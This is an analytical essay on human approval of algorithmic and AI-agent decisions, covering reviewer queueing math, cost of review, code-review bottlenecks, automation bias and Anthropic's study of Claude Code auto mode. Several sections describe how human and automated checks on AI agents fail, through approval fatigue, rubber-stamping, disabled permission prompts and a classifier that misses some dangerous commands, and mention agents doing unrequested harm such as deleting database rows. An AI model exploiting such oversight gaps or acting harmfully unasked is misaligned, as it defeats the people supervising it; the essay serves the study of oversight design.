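Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms, thinks many oversight rules do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that they mostly can't. (The experiments on catch rates help show how far this is true.) As a result, the rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy a program that wrongly flags many people for benefit fraud and defend it by saying that caseworkers make the final decisions. When the errors come to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworkers.

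Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't give the public this say.

The main reply is that people in these systems do more than catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons and taking responsibility. A claimant who loses a benefit can ask a named official why, and a tribunal can question that official's reasons. If everyone involved can blame the software, the claimant may have nobody to appeal to, as happened to the loan applicant between SCHUFA and the lender. An official might therefore be worth having even if they catch few of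 the mistakes.

But naming someone doesn't ensure that the right person answers for a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A caseworker with two minutes per file and no access to the evidence would be one. It would be fairer to hold accountable the manager who chose the software and set the two-minute limit.

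Green's critique and the reply are therefore partly about different things. The reply gives a good reason to name a responsible person and to offer an appeal, but an organization can do both without having someone approve every decision in advance. For a suspended phone line, a manager who answers for the policy and a reviewer who can restore service within the hour may protect customers better than an employee who approves every suspension without reading it. But a missile strike can't be appealed, so a check can protect the people in the building only if it happens before the launch.

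## What does approval cost, and when does it become the bottleneck?

An organisation that holds decisions for approval has to pay reviewers and accept a delay on each decision. In the telecom example, the software proposes 50 repairs an hour and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each one, so every hour brings five hours of work. Five reviewers would never catch up, because they would have no spare time to clear a backlog.

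### The queue for a reviewer

Five reviewers can check 50 proposals an hour only if none of them is ever idle. But masts fail at irregular intervals, so some reviewers run out of work in quiet spells, and they can't use that lost time later, when proposals pile up. If the team has no spare capacity, its backlog keeps growing on average.

The Erlang C formula, which Agner Krarup Erlang worked out in 1917 to calculate how long callers would wait at a telephone exchange, also applies to approvals. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses it to estimate how long an agent waits for a person. The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, with most short and a few long, and that all reviewers take proposals from one queue.

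Let *λ* be the number of proposals per hour, *μ* the number that one reviewer can check per hour, and *c* the number of reviewers. The workload is *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ*, which here is 50 ÷ 10 = 5. The chance that a new proposal has to wait is

*P* = *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

where *B* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), and *A* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The average wait is *P* divided by the team's spare capacity, *cμ* − *λ*.

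With six reviewers, *A* is about 91 and *B* about 130, so *P* is 0.59. The team can check 60 proposals an hour and receives 50, leaving spare capacity of 10 an hour. The average wait is therefore 0.059 hours, or about 3.5 minutes. A seventh reviewer cuts it to about one minute.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait at 50 proposals an hour | Average wait at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
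| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 3.5 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 7 | 71% | 1 minute | 3.7 minutes |
| 8 | 63% | 20 seconds | 1.1 minutes |

Six reviewers seem able to handle 50 proposals an hour, but if volume rises by 20%, their queue never stops growing. The operator might cause that rise by adding a new type of repair or by setting the software to send more cases for approval. Besanson concludes that an organisation can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing, because every stricter rule lengthens the queue.

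With six reviewers and 50 proposals an hour, a proposal takes about 9.5 minutes from arrival to answer, including both the wait for a reviewer and the check itself. About eight proposals are therefore waiting or being checked at any moment. If each one concerns a broken mast, about eight masts are always out of service because a reviewer has not yet approved the proposal.

These averages describe an ordinary day. When a storm cuts power across a region, many masts fail together, and the software may propose 600 repairs almost at once. At six minutes per check, six reviewers need ten hours to get through them, so the last mast waits that long for approval even if no other work arrives. If the usual 50 proposals an hour keep coming, the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour and takes 60 hours to clear.

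Besanson compares the wait for approval with how long people can still easily undo the action, and has the software cancel any action that no reviewer answers in time. In one example, the software cancels a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within ten minutes. Cancelling by default is sensible for purchases, because the company can usually place the order later, but not for mast repairs.

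*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proves that when the review needed to meet a safety standard exceeds the reviewers' capacity in the long run, no policy can both meet the standard and keep the queue finite. Better scheduling is therefore not enough, and the organisation has to add reviewers or take in fewer tasks. The amount of review needed also changes with the software's reliability, so a team that is large enough one month may be too small after a bad update.

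### When a review pays for itself

Adding reviewers makes sense only if their work is worth more than it costs. As a rough rule, review pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm > cost of review + cost of delay.

A review is worthwhile when the average harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Harm here means the extra cost of letting a wrong action run instead of stopping it. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour, so a six-minute review costs $10. If delay costs nothing, 1% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, a review is worthwhile only when the harm from a wrong action exceeds $10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5), or $2,000.

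The operator spends $12,000 in a day on 1,200 reviews. Reviewers stop six of the 12 wrong repairs, so the operator spends $2,000 for each one stopped. If a wrong restart does $200 of harm, which is plausible for a mast that was already down, the reviews prevent $1,200 of damage.

Review becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If only 0.1% of its proposals are wrong, the harm from a mistake must exceed $20,000 to justify review. Reviewers are as good as before and each review still costs $10, but they now read 2,000 proposals for every mistake they stop, instead of 200.

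The table also includes the cost of delay. At an assumed outage cost of $1 a minute, the 9.5 minutes from proposal to answer cost $9.50.

| Error rate | Wrong proposals a day | Harm needed if delay is free | Harm needed if delay costs $9.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | $200 | $390 |
| 1% | 12 | $2,000 | $3,900 |
| 0.1% | About 1 | $20,000 | $39,000 |

Delay nearly doubles the harm needed to justify approval, because correct repairs wait too. It also affects how many reviewers to hire. A seventh reviewer costs $100 an hour and shortens the wait for each of 50 proposals an hour by about 2.6 minutes, which prevents about 130 minutes of outage. At $60 per hour of outage, that saves about $130, so the extra reviewer is worth hiring.

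Delay can also do more harm than the lost time alone, because it limits how often software can act. Google's software adjusts the cooling in its data centres every few minutes, and few of those adjustments would be worth $10 of an engineer's time.

The table also helps explain why companies often start with approval and drop it later. With a new system, the operator has to allow for an error rate of 10%, where review is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $200. As the system's record improves, that threshold rises, and review is worthwhile for fewer kinds of decision. The threshold may rise faster than the table shows, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the mistakes at an error rate of 0.1%, a mistake would have to cost more than $40,000 to justify review, even if review caused no delay.

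Review is still worth the money for excellent software when a mistake would be disastrous. Suppose a wrong change to a routing filter would cost $50 million by shutting down the national network, and the software makes such a mistake once in 100,000 changes. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes prevents an average of $250 of harm per change, enough to pay an engineer for two and a half hours at $100 an hour. Delay adds little cost because most filter changes can wait.

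Review can also pay for itself when errors are concentrated in cases the software can identify. In the earlier example of escalation by uncertainty, the software passed its 60 least certain repairs to reviewers, and seven of the day's 12 mistakes were among them. Reviewing those 60 pays if a mistake costs more than about $170, whereas reviewing the other 1,140 pays only if it costs more than about $4,600. Reviewing the 60 would also take only a quarter of one reviewer's time.

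The rule's simplifications can mislead. It leaves out correct proposals that reviewers reject, each of which may send a technician on a pointless trip. It also treats errors as independent. If the software has misdiagnosed 300 masts for the same reason, a reviewer who spots the first mistake can stop the other 299, so that review is worth far more than average. The rule also omits the value of having a named person answer for a decision.

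*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also makes the penalty for delay proportional to the wait. When reviewers reach their limit, its method allows the software a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases to them. This keeps the queue short, but which errors get through then depends partly on how busy the reviewers are.

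### Approval boards in software companies

The break-even rule assumes that reviewers catch some errors, but evidence from software companies suggests that one common form of approval slows work without making changes safer.

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and operate software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software if their company required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. An earlier book from the same research, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that companies with external approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure.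 The book concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process.

According to DORA, teams respond to slow approval by saving up changes and releasing them in large batches. When 40 changes go live together and something breaks, any of the 40 could be the cause, and the failure is likely to affect more of the system. DORA's data supported this link between extra approvals, larger batches and more failures.

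But a survey can't show that the boards caused the poor results. A company with fragile systems has more reason to set up a board, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Companies with boards didn't have fewer failures, but this is weaker evidence against boards than it looks, because some of those companies might have had even more failures without one.

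The finding is also not an argument against all human approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch common faults. It warns that board members may be too far from the work to understand a change, and that sending every change through the same process leaves less attention for the risky ones. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. For the telecom operator, this favours approval by an engineer on shift who knows the local network over approval at a weekly meeting, and sending that engineer fewer proposals.

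### Code review since AI started writing the code

Code review has become a bottleneck too, because AI has made code much faster to write. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which somebody else checks before it joins the shared code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes data that Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. In that data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the average pull request was 154% larger. Their companies were no faster at delivering software overall.

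*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and they did so in ten months. By then, the company's total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The company had adopted AI eagerly and paid for unlimited use, so its experience may be more extreme than most.

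Much of the delay happens before a reviewer starts reading the pull request. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* found that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times longer for a reviewer than others did, but reviewers then finished them twice as fast. LinearB, which sells measurement tools, based the report on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Teams accepted 32.7% of the AI-generated ones, compared with 84.4% of those written by hand.

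A low acceptance rate may mean that much of the code was bad, in which case the break-even rule strongly favours reviewing it. But some pull requests may fail because nobody takes responsibility for them. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish article on newer LinearB data, reports that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through review. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, 37% of agents' pull requests were merged in that time.

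Unfinished work is therefore piling up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, reported that activity on changes still in progress was 40% higher in August 2026 than in the first quarter, while activity on the shared code was only 17% higher. The newsletter explains the delay with Little's Law, which says that the average time a task takes, in weeks, equals the number of tasks in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that finishes ten changes a week with 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks per change. If AI raises the number in progress to 40 and the team still finishes ten a week, the average rises to four weeks.

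Programmers spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed comments from 1,110 Google engineers and called this the "verification tax". Colleagues do some of this checking, since an author can take minutes to generate a huge change that someone else must read line by line. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), AI saves time only if reviewing its work and redoing what goes wrong takes people less time than doing the task by hand.

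The telecom operator can apply the same test. Suppose an engineer needs eight minutes to diagnose and restart a mast without the software, and six minutes to check a proposal from it. If one repair in 200 is wrong, is approved anyway and takes three hours to fix, rework adds almost another minute per repair on average. The software then saves about one minute per repair, although it produces each proposal in seconds.

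Some companies run Claude Code in auto mode, which removes approvals during a task. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than other users. This fits the idea that waiting for approval slows the work, especially since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests anyway.

But these users chose auto mode, which may attract programmers who are already productive or whose work suits long unattended tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were producing far more pull requests than their coworkers even before they adopted the tools. Anthropic would need to assign auto mode at random to learn how much of the 25% it causes. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful they are.

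Auto mode can also move the queue from approving agents' actions to reviewing their finished work. At Adobe and Nuro, agents work without interruption and then hand pull requests to engineers for review. If a team's reviewers are already busy 83% of the time, like the telecom operator's six, 25% more pull requests would take 104% of their time.

### Oversight saturation

In the queue calculation, reviewers spend an average of six minutes on each proposal however many are waiting, but real reviewers can speed up. Six people would have to spend only 36 seconds on each proposal to clear 600 in an hour. The queue would stay short, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the team was keeping up.

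*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act too quickly and on too large a scale for the people overseeing them to keep up. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve them by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can begin long before any failure reveals it.

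He and colleagues recorded something close to this. As the load doubled, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. About half continued to get an approval with no comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. The reviewers' extra work went almost entirely into approvals without comments, though good code may not need any.

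Over the same period, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. The lost reviews may have been catching few problems, or the AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught as many. The measure may also be too crude, since He and colleagues note that reversals miss some defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage could still appear.

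Automated reviewers don't clearly reduce the load on human reviewers. In a survey at a large multinational, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports hearing that some developers approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded.

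Faster review costs less but can be worse value if reviewers miss more errors. If the telecom reviewers halved their time to three minutes, each check would cost $5. But if they then caught only a fifth of the errors instead of half, an error would have to cause $2,500 in harm, up from $2,000, to justify the review.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. Slowing down does little harm in an office that processes invoices, but a telecom operator can't do it in a storm, because masts would stay off the air when people most need to call for help. The operator can pay to keep extra engineers on call, or let the software restart failed masts without approval and save its reviewers for riskier changes.

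Some large operators already doubt that approval can keep pace. Emma Smith, head of security at the mobile operator Vodafone, told a conference in March 2026 that a human in the loop was not the long-term solution, "certainly on scaled operations", according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). She was discussing defence against cyberattacks, where a delay helps the attacker, and said that Vodafone relied least on security controls that depend on human behaviour. A backlog of approvals doesn't show that the software is ready to act alone, however, and Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx objected that many organisations are not mature enough to hand their security to AI.

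## How often do reviewers catch wrong decisions?

The break-even calculations for the telecom operator assumed that reviewers catch half of the wrong repairs, which may be too high. In several experiments, people caught between about one in seven and just under half of the errors they were shown.

The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because an approved mistake that causes no visible trouble may never be discovered. Researchers either plant errors and count how many reviewers notice them, or study cases where a real fault gave reviewers bad advice for a while.

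### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic planted errors to test whether Claude Code's auto mode was as safe as asking the user. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or refused requests to run commands, as an ordinary user would. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

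Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automatic checker that replaces the user in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
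| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the checker, about 5%. Organisations often keep a reviewer in the hope of catching what software misses, but adding the testers to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands the checker missed than on the ones it blocked, so people and software seem to have found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

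The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

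If the telecom reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, they would stop fewer than two of the day's 12 wrong repairs, and a wrong repair would have to cost about $7,400, rather than $2,000, to justify a $10 review. If they caught 5%, it would have to cost $20,000. Six reviewers sharing 50 proposals an hour would each reach their fiftieth after about six hours, near the end of a shift. The comparison is rough, because an engineer who spends six minutes on each proposal works differently from a programmer who clicks through prompts during another task.

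### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The catch rate among real users could be higher, because programmers whose own files are at stake have more reason to read a command than testers in an environment built for a study.

Other features of the study, however, tend to make 13.6% an overestimate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Even more testers would probably have missed a subtler mistake, such as a correct command aimed at the wrong server. The true rate for working programmers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but they would have to catch these commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the checker.

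The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate because Anthropic didn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each session. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to have seen 50 prompts before it appeared, some of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the checker would still have let 11% of these commands through.

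### Prompts, plans and flagged sessions

In records of ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task. Neither figure measures how often users catch wrong decisions, because most prompts concern safe commands that a careful user would approve too, and someone may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Still, the gap suggests that users pay attention selectively, and that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will object when asked about something they have an opinion on.

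Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval step that prompts users too often can therefore cover fewer actions than one that prompts them rarely.

Anthropic then looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held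 at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures cover only suspicious sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode. Users also chose their mode. If people who work on live systems were more likely to keep manual approval, their sessions would contain more serious harm no matter how well they reviewed.

If the model that graded the sessions missed the same kinds of harmful action as the checker, those actions would go uncounted and auto mode would look safer than it was. Having people outside Anthropic grade a sample of the sessions would show whether this happened.

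### Pilots who approved more than they expected

Airline pilots also have trouble with approval, even though they have far more at stake than software users, who might be careless because little usually goes wrong. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. The cockpit automation proposed how to carry out each instruction and needed the pilot's consent to proceed. Every descent contained a different planted conflict.

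*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, as when a controller clears the aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries it out in an unwanted way.

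Pilots often missed the conflicts and so failed to stop the proposed action, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes flight computers that delete every altitude limit stored for the descent when the pilot enters a new runway, because the old limits may no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots tend to check the indications they expect to change, so they see the new runway on the display and often don't notice that the limits are gone.

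A telecom reviewer could make the same mistake with a restart that also loads a newer configuration file. The reviewer would confirm that the right mast is restarting and have no reason to check what else the command does.

In the simulator, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. When a system loaded instructions into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice an impossible descent, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that wasn't broken.

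*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind the experiment, linked poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in automated systems. A pilot who trusts the controller may accept an instruction because of who sent it. Similarly, a telecom reviewer may approve a change because a respected colleague requested it.

A second reviewer also helps less than one might expect. Olson cites research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors because both pilots understood the situation in much the same way. The three Citibank employees had this problem when they all misread the payment software in the same way.

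Olson and Sarter planted a conflict in every descent, but such conflicts are rare on normal flights. By the third or fourth descent, their pilots had more reason than usual to be on guard, so pilots may miss a larger share of conflicts in ordinary flying.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Cluttered displays may explain some of the pilots' misses, but automation bias also affects people who have the contrary evidence right in front of them. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. About a third of the experiments were in healthcare. The most common measure was how often people agreed with incorrect advice, which is the share of wrong advice they failed to catch.

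In one experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to a standard category of suspicion after seeing the category an AI suggested. In another, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, some with an automated diagnosis attached. Half of the doctors were cardiology fellows, who were training as heart specialists.

| Who judged | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
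|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Cardiology fellows reading ECGs | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other doctors reading ECGs | 86.4% | 27.4% |

The last column is close to the catch rate but may slightly understate it, because a radiologist can reject the suggested category and still pick another wrong one. When the software was wrong, even the best group was wrong more than half the time.

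The five groups performed almost equally well without wrong advice (first column), and the doctors who weren't heart specialists did slightly better than the fellows. Clear differences appeared only when the advice was bad. An organisation that judges its reviewers by their ordinary results therefore won't learn which of them would stop a mistake.

Across the 35 studies, Romeo and Conti found that professional experience was the most important protection, though an incomplete one. A sceptical attitude was much less reliable. Radiologists in one study rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality but still relied on it. In a study of how much people knew about AI, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, those with very little tended to avoid it, and experts struck the best balance. Among Olson's pilots, too, those with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft did worst. Olson suggests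 that they had forgotten some of their initial training and not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

Time pressure and harder decisions made people rely more on the AI. An earlier review that Romeo and Conti cite found that people are more likely to wrongly trust software when checking its answer takes more effort. It also found that accurate software makes the problem worse, because people have learned that checking rarely finds an error.

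People also found it harder to notice something the AI had overlooked than to notice a false alarm. An approval step does not catch these oversights. If the telecom software wrongly classifies a mast as healthy, it proposes no repair, so the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject.

Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one of them, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to use an algorithm's scores to decide which teachers' contracts to end. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one. Reviewers who follow advice this selectively do overrule the software, but in ways that make the decisions less fair.

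The review is better evidence about when automation bias occurs than about how common it is. Romeo and Conti included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers who study a bias tend to create situations where it can appear. In the ECG experiment, half of the single automated diagnoses were wrong. Few organisations would deploy software with that error rate, and doctors who used it every day would soon stop trusting it.

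### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Reviewers can also reject correct proposals, so the errors they catch are only part of their effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is similar to an approval step.

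On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

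In one task from the same set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers were right only 69% of the time. In another, identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

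The arithmetic of an approval step explains how a reviewer can do damage. Suppose the error rate is *e*, the catch rate is *c*, and the reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the right proposals. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

At the telecom operator's error rate of 1%, reviewers who catch half of the wrong repairs stop six a day. If they also reject 1% of the 1,188 correct repairs, they block about 12 good ones and so make more mistakes than they prevent. Few managers would notice such a low rate of wrong rejections. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would have to reject fewer than about one correct repair in 700 to prevent more mistakes than they make.

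Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equal, as does most of the research that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Mistakes at an approval step are often unequal, since rejecting a good restart does far less harm than approving a bad change to a routing filter. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may therefore still be worth having for filter changes, and the meta-analysis is a stronger argument against reviewing restarts than against reviewing those changes.

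These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and do the calculations. The results were similar across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

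The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers measured the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, two analyses that used different studies and methods agree, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the early experiments.

### Call screeners who overruled a faulty score

Some reviewers do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate each report of suspected neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that turned government records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the call as a mandatory investigation,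 and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the program wrong data. For example, some database queries returned zero for families that did have a history. The researchers calculated what each score should have been, compared it with the score the screener saw, and looked at what the screener did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction.

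Screeners investigated calls with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was correct, which would not have happened if they had simply followed the program. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only around 30% of the others. When a call should have been marked as mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

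The outcomes of the investigations suggest that they were right. Among investigated calls in that 11 to 15 range, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all calls that the program marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it had marked by mistake. Part of that 43% therefore reflects a general willingness to overrule the program rather than an ability to tell which scores were wrong.

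The screeners used the program's scores, and many noticed when a score didn't fit the call. After the program's introduction, they investigated 71% of truly high-risk calls, up from 58%, while still investigating about 45% of all calls.

### What the screeners had that others lacked

The most important difference is probably that the screeners had evidence the program never used. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the original records and see the family history that the fault had turned into a zero. The radiologists were looking at the same image as the AI, and once they had seen its answer, an ambiguous shadow could easily seem to support it. The pilots had the information they needed, but it was hard to find on a crowded page.

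De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screeners had time to look at the records and had learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to reach a judgment without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the open question of whether staff hired later would do as well. A telecom operator faces the same question, since engineers who have only ever approved the software's diagnoses may never learn to make their own.

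The county also didn't expect hotline staff to follow the score every time, and they overruled a third of the mandatory markings even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Claude Code users, by contrast, refuse 3% of prompts. Disagreeing with the software several times a day requires people to keep forming their own view, and they can easily get out of that habit if they disagree only once a week.

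The screeners' task also differed from an approval step in a way that probably helped. The program gave them a number and left them to decide, whereas a reviewer receives a finished decision and only has to say yes. The hotline's success is therefore better evidence for letting people decide with software's advice than for asking them to approve its decisions.

It is hard to say how much each of these conditions mattered because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers studied past events and couldn't vary one condition at a time. However, they have an advantage over most of the laboratory studies because the screeners were professionals handling real reports about children.

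The telecom operator could reproduce some of these conditions by letting its engineers phone a technician at the mast, which would give them information the software lacks. An engineer who sees only the software's summary and a button is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The hotline staff had time to think about each call, but a reviewer with a long queue may be too tired to do so by the end of it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to examine whether sending such a reviewer more decisions can make a system less safe. Turan assumed a pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in real reviewers.

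The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning they should wait for a person or not run at all, and 42 as safe. An AI model gave most actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and simple rules scored the clear cases. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depended on how many actions had come before:

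*r* = 1 − 0.02 × (number reviewed − *C*), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2.

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every wrong decision up to the 25th action, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer for the best result | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
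|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

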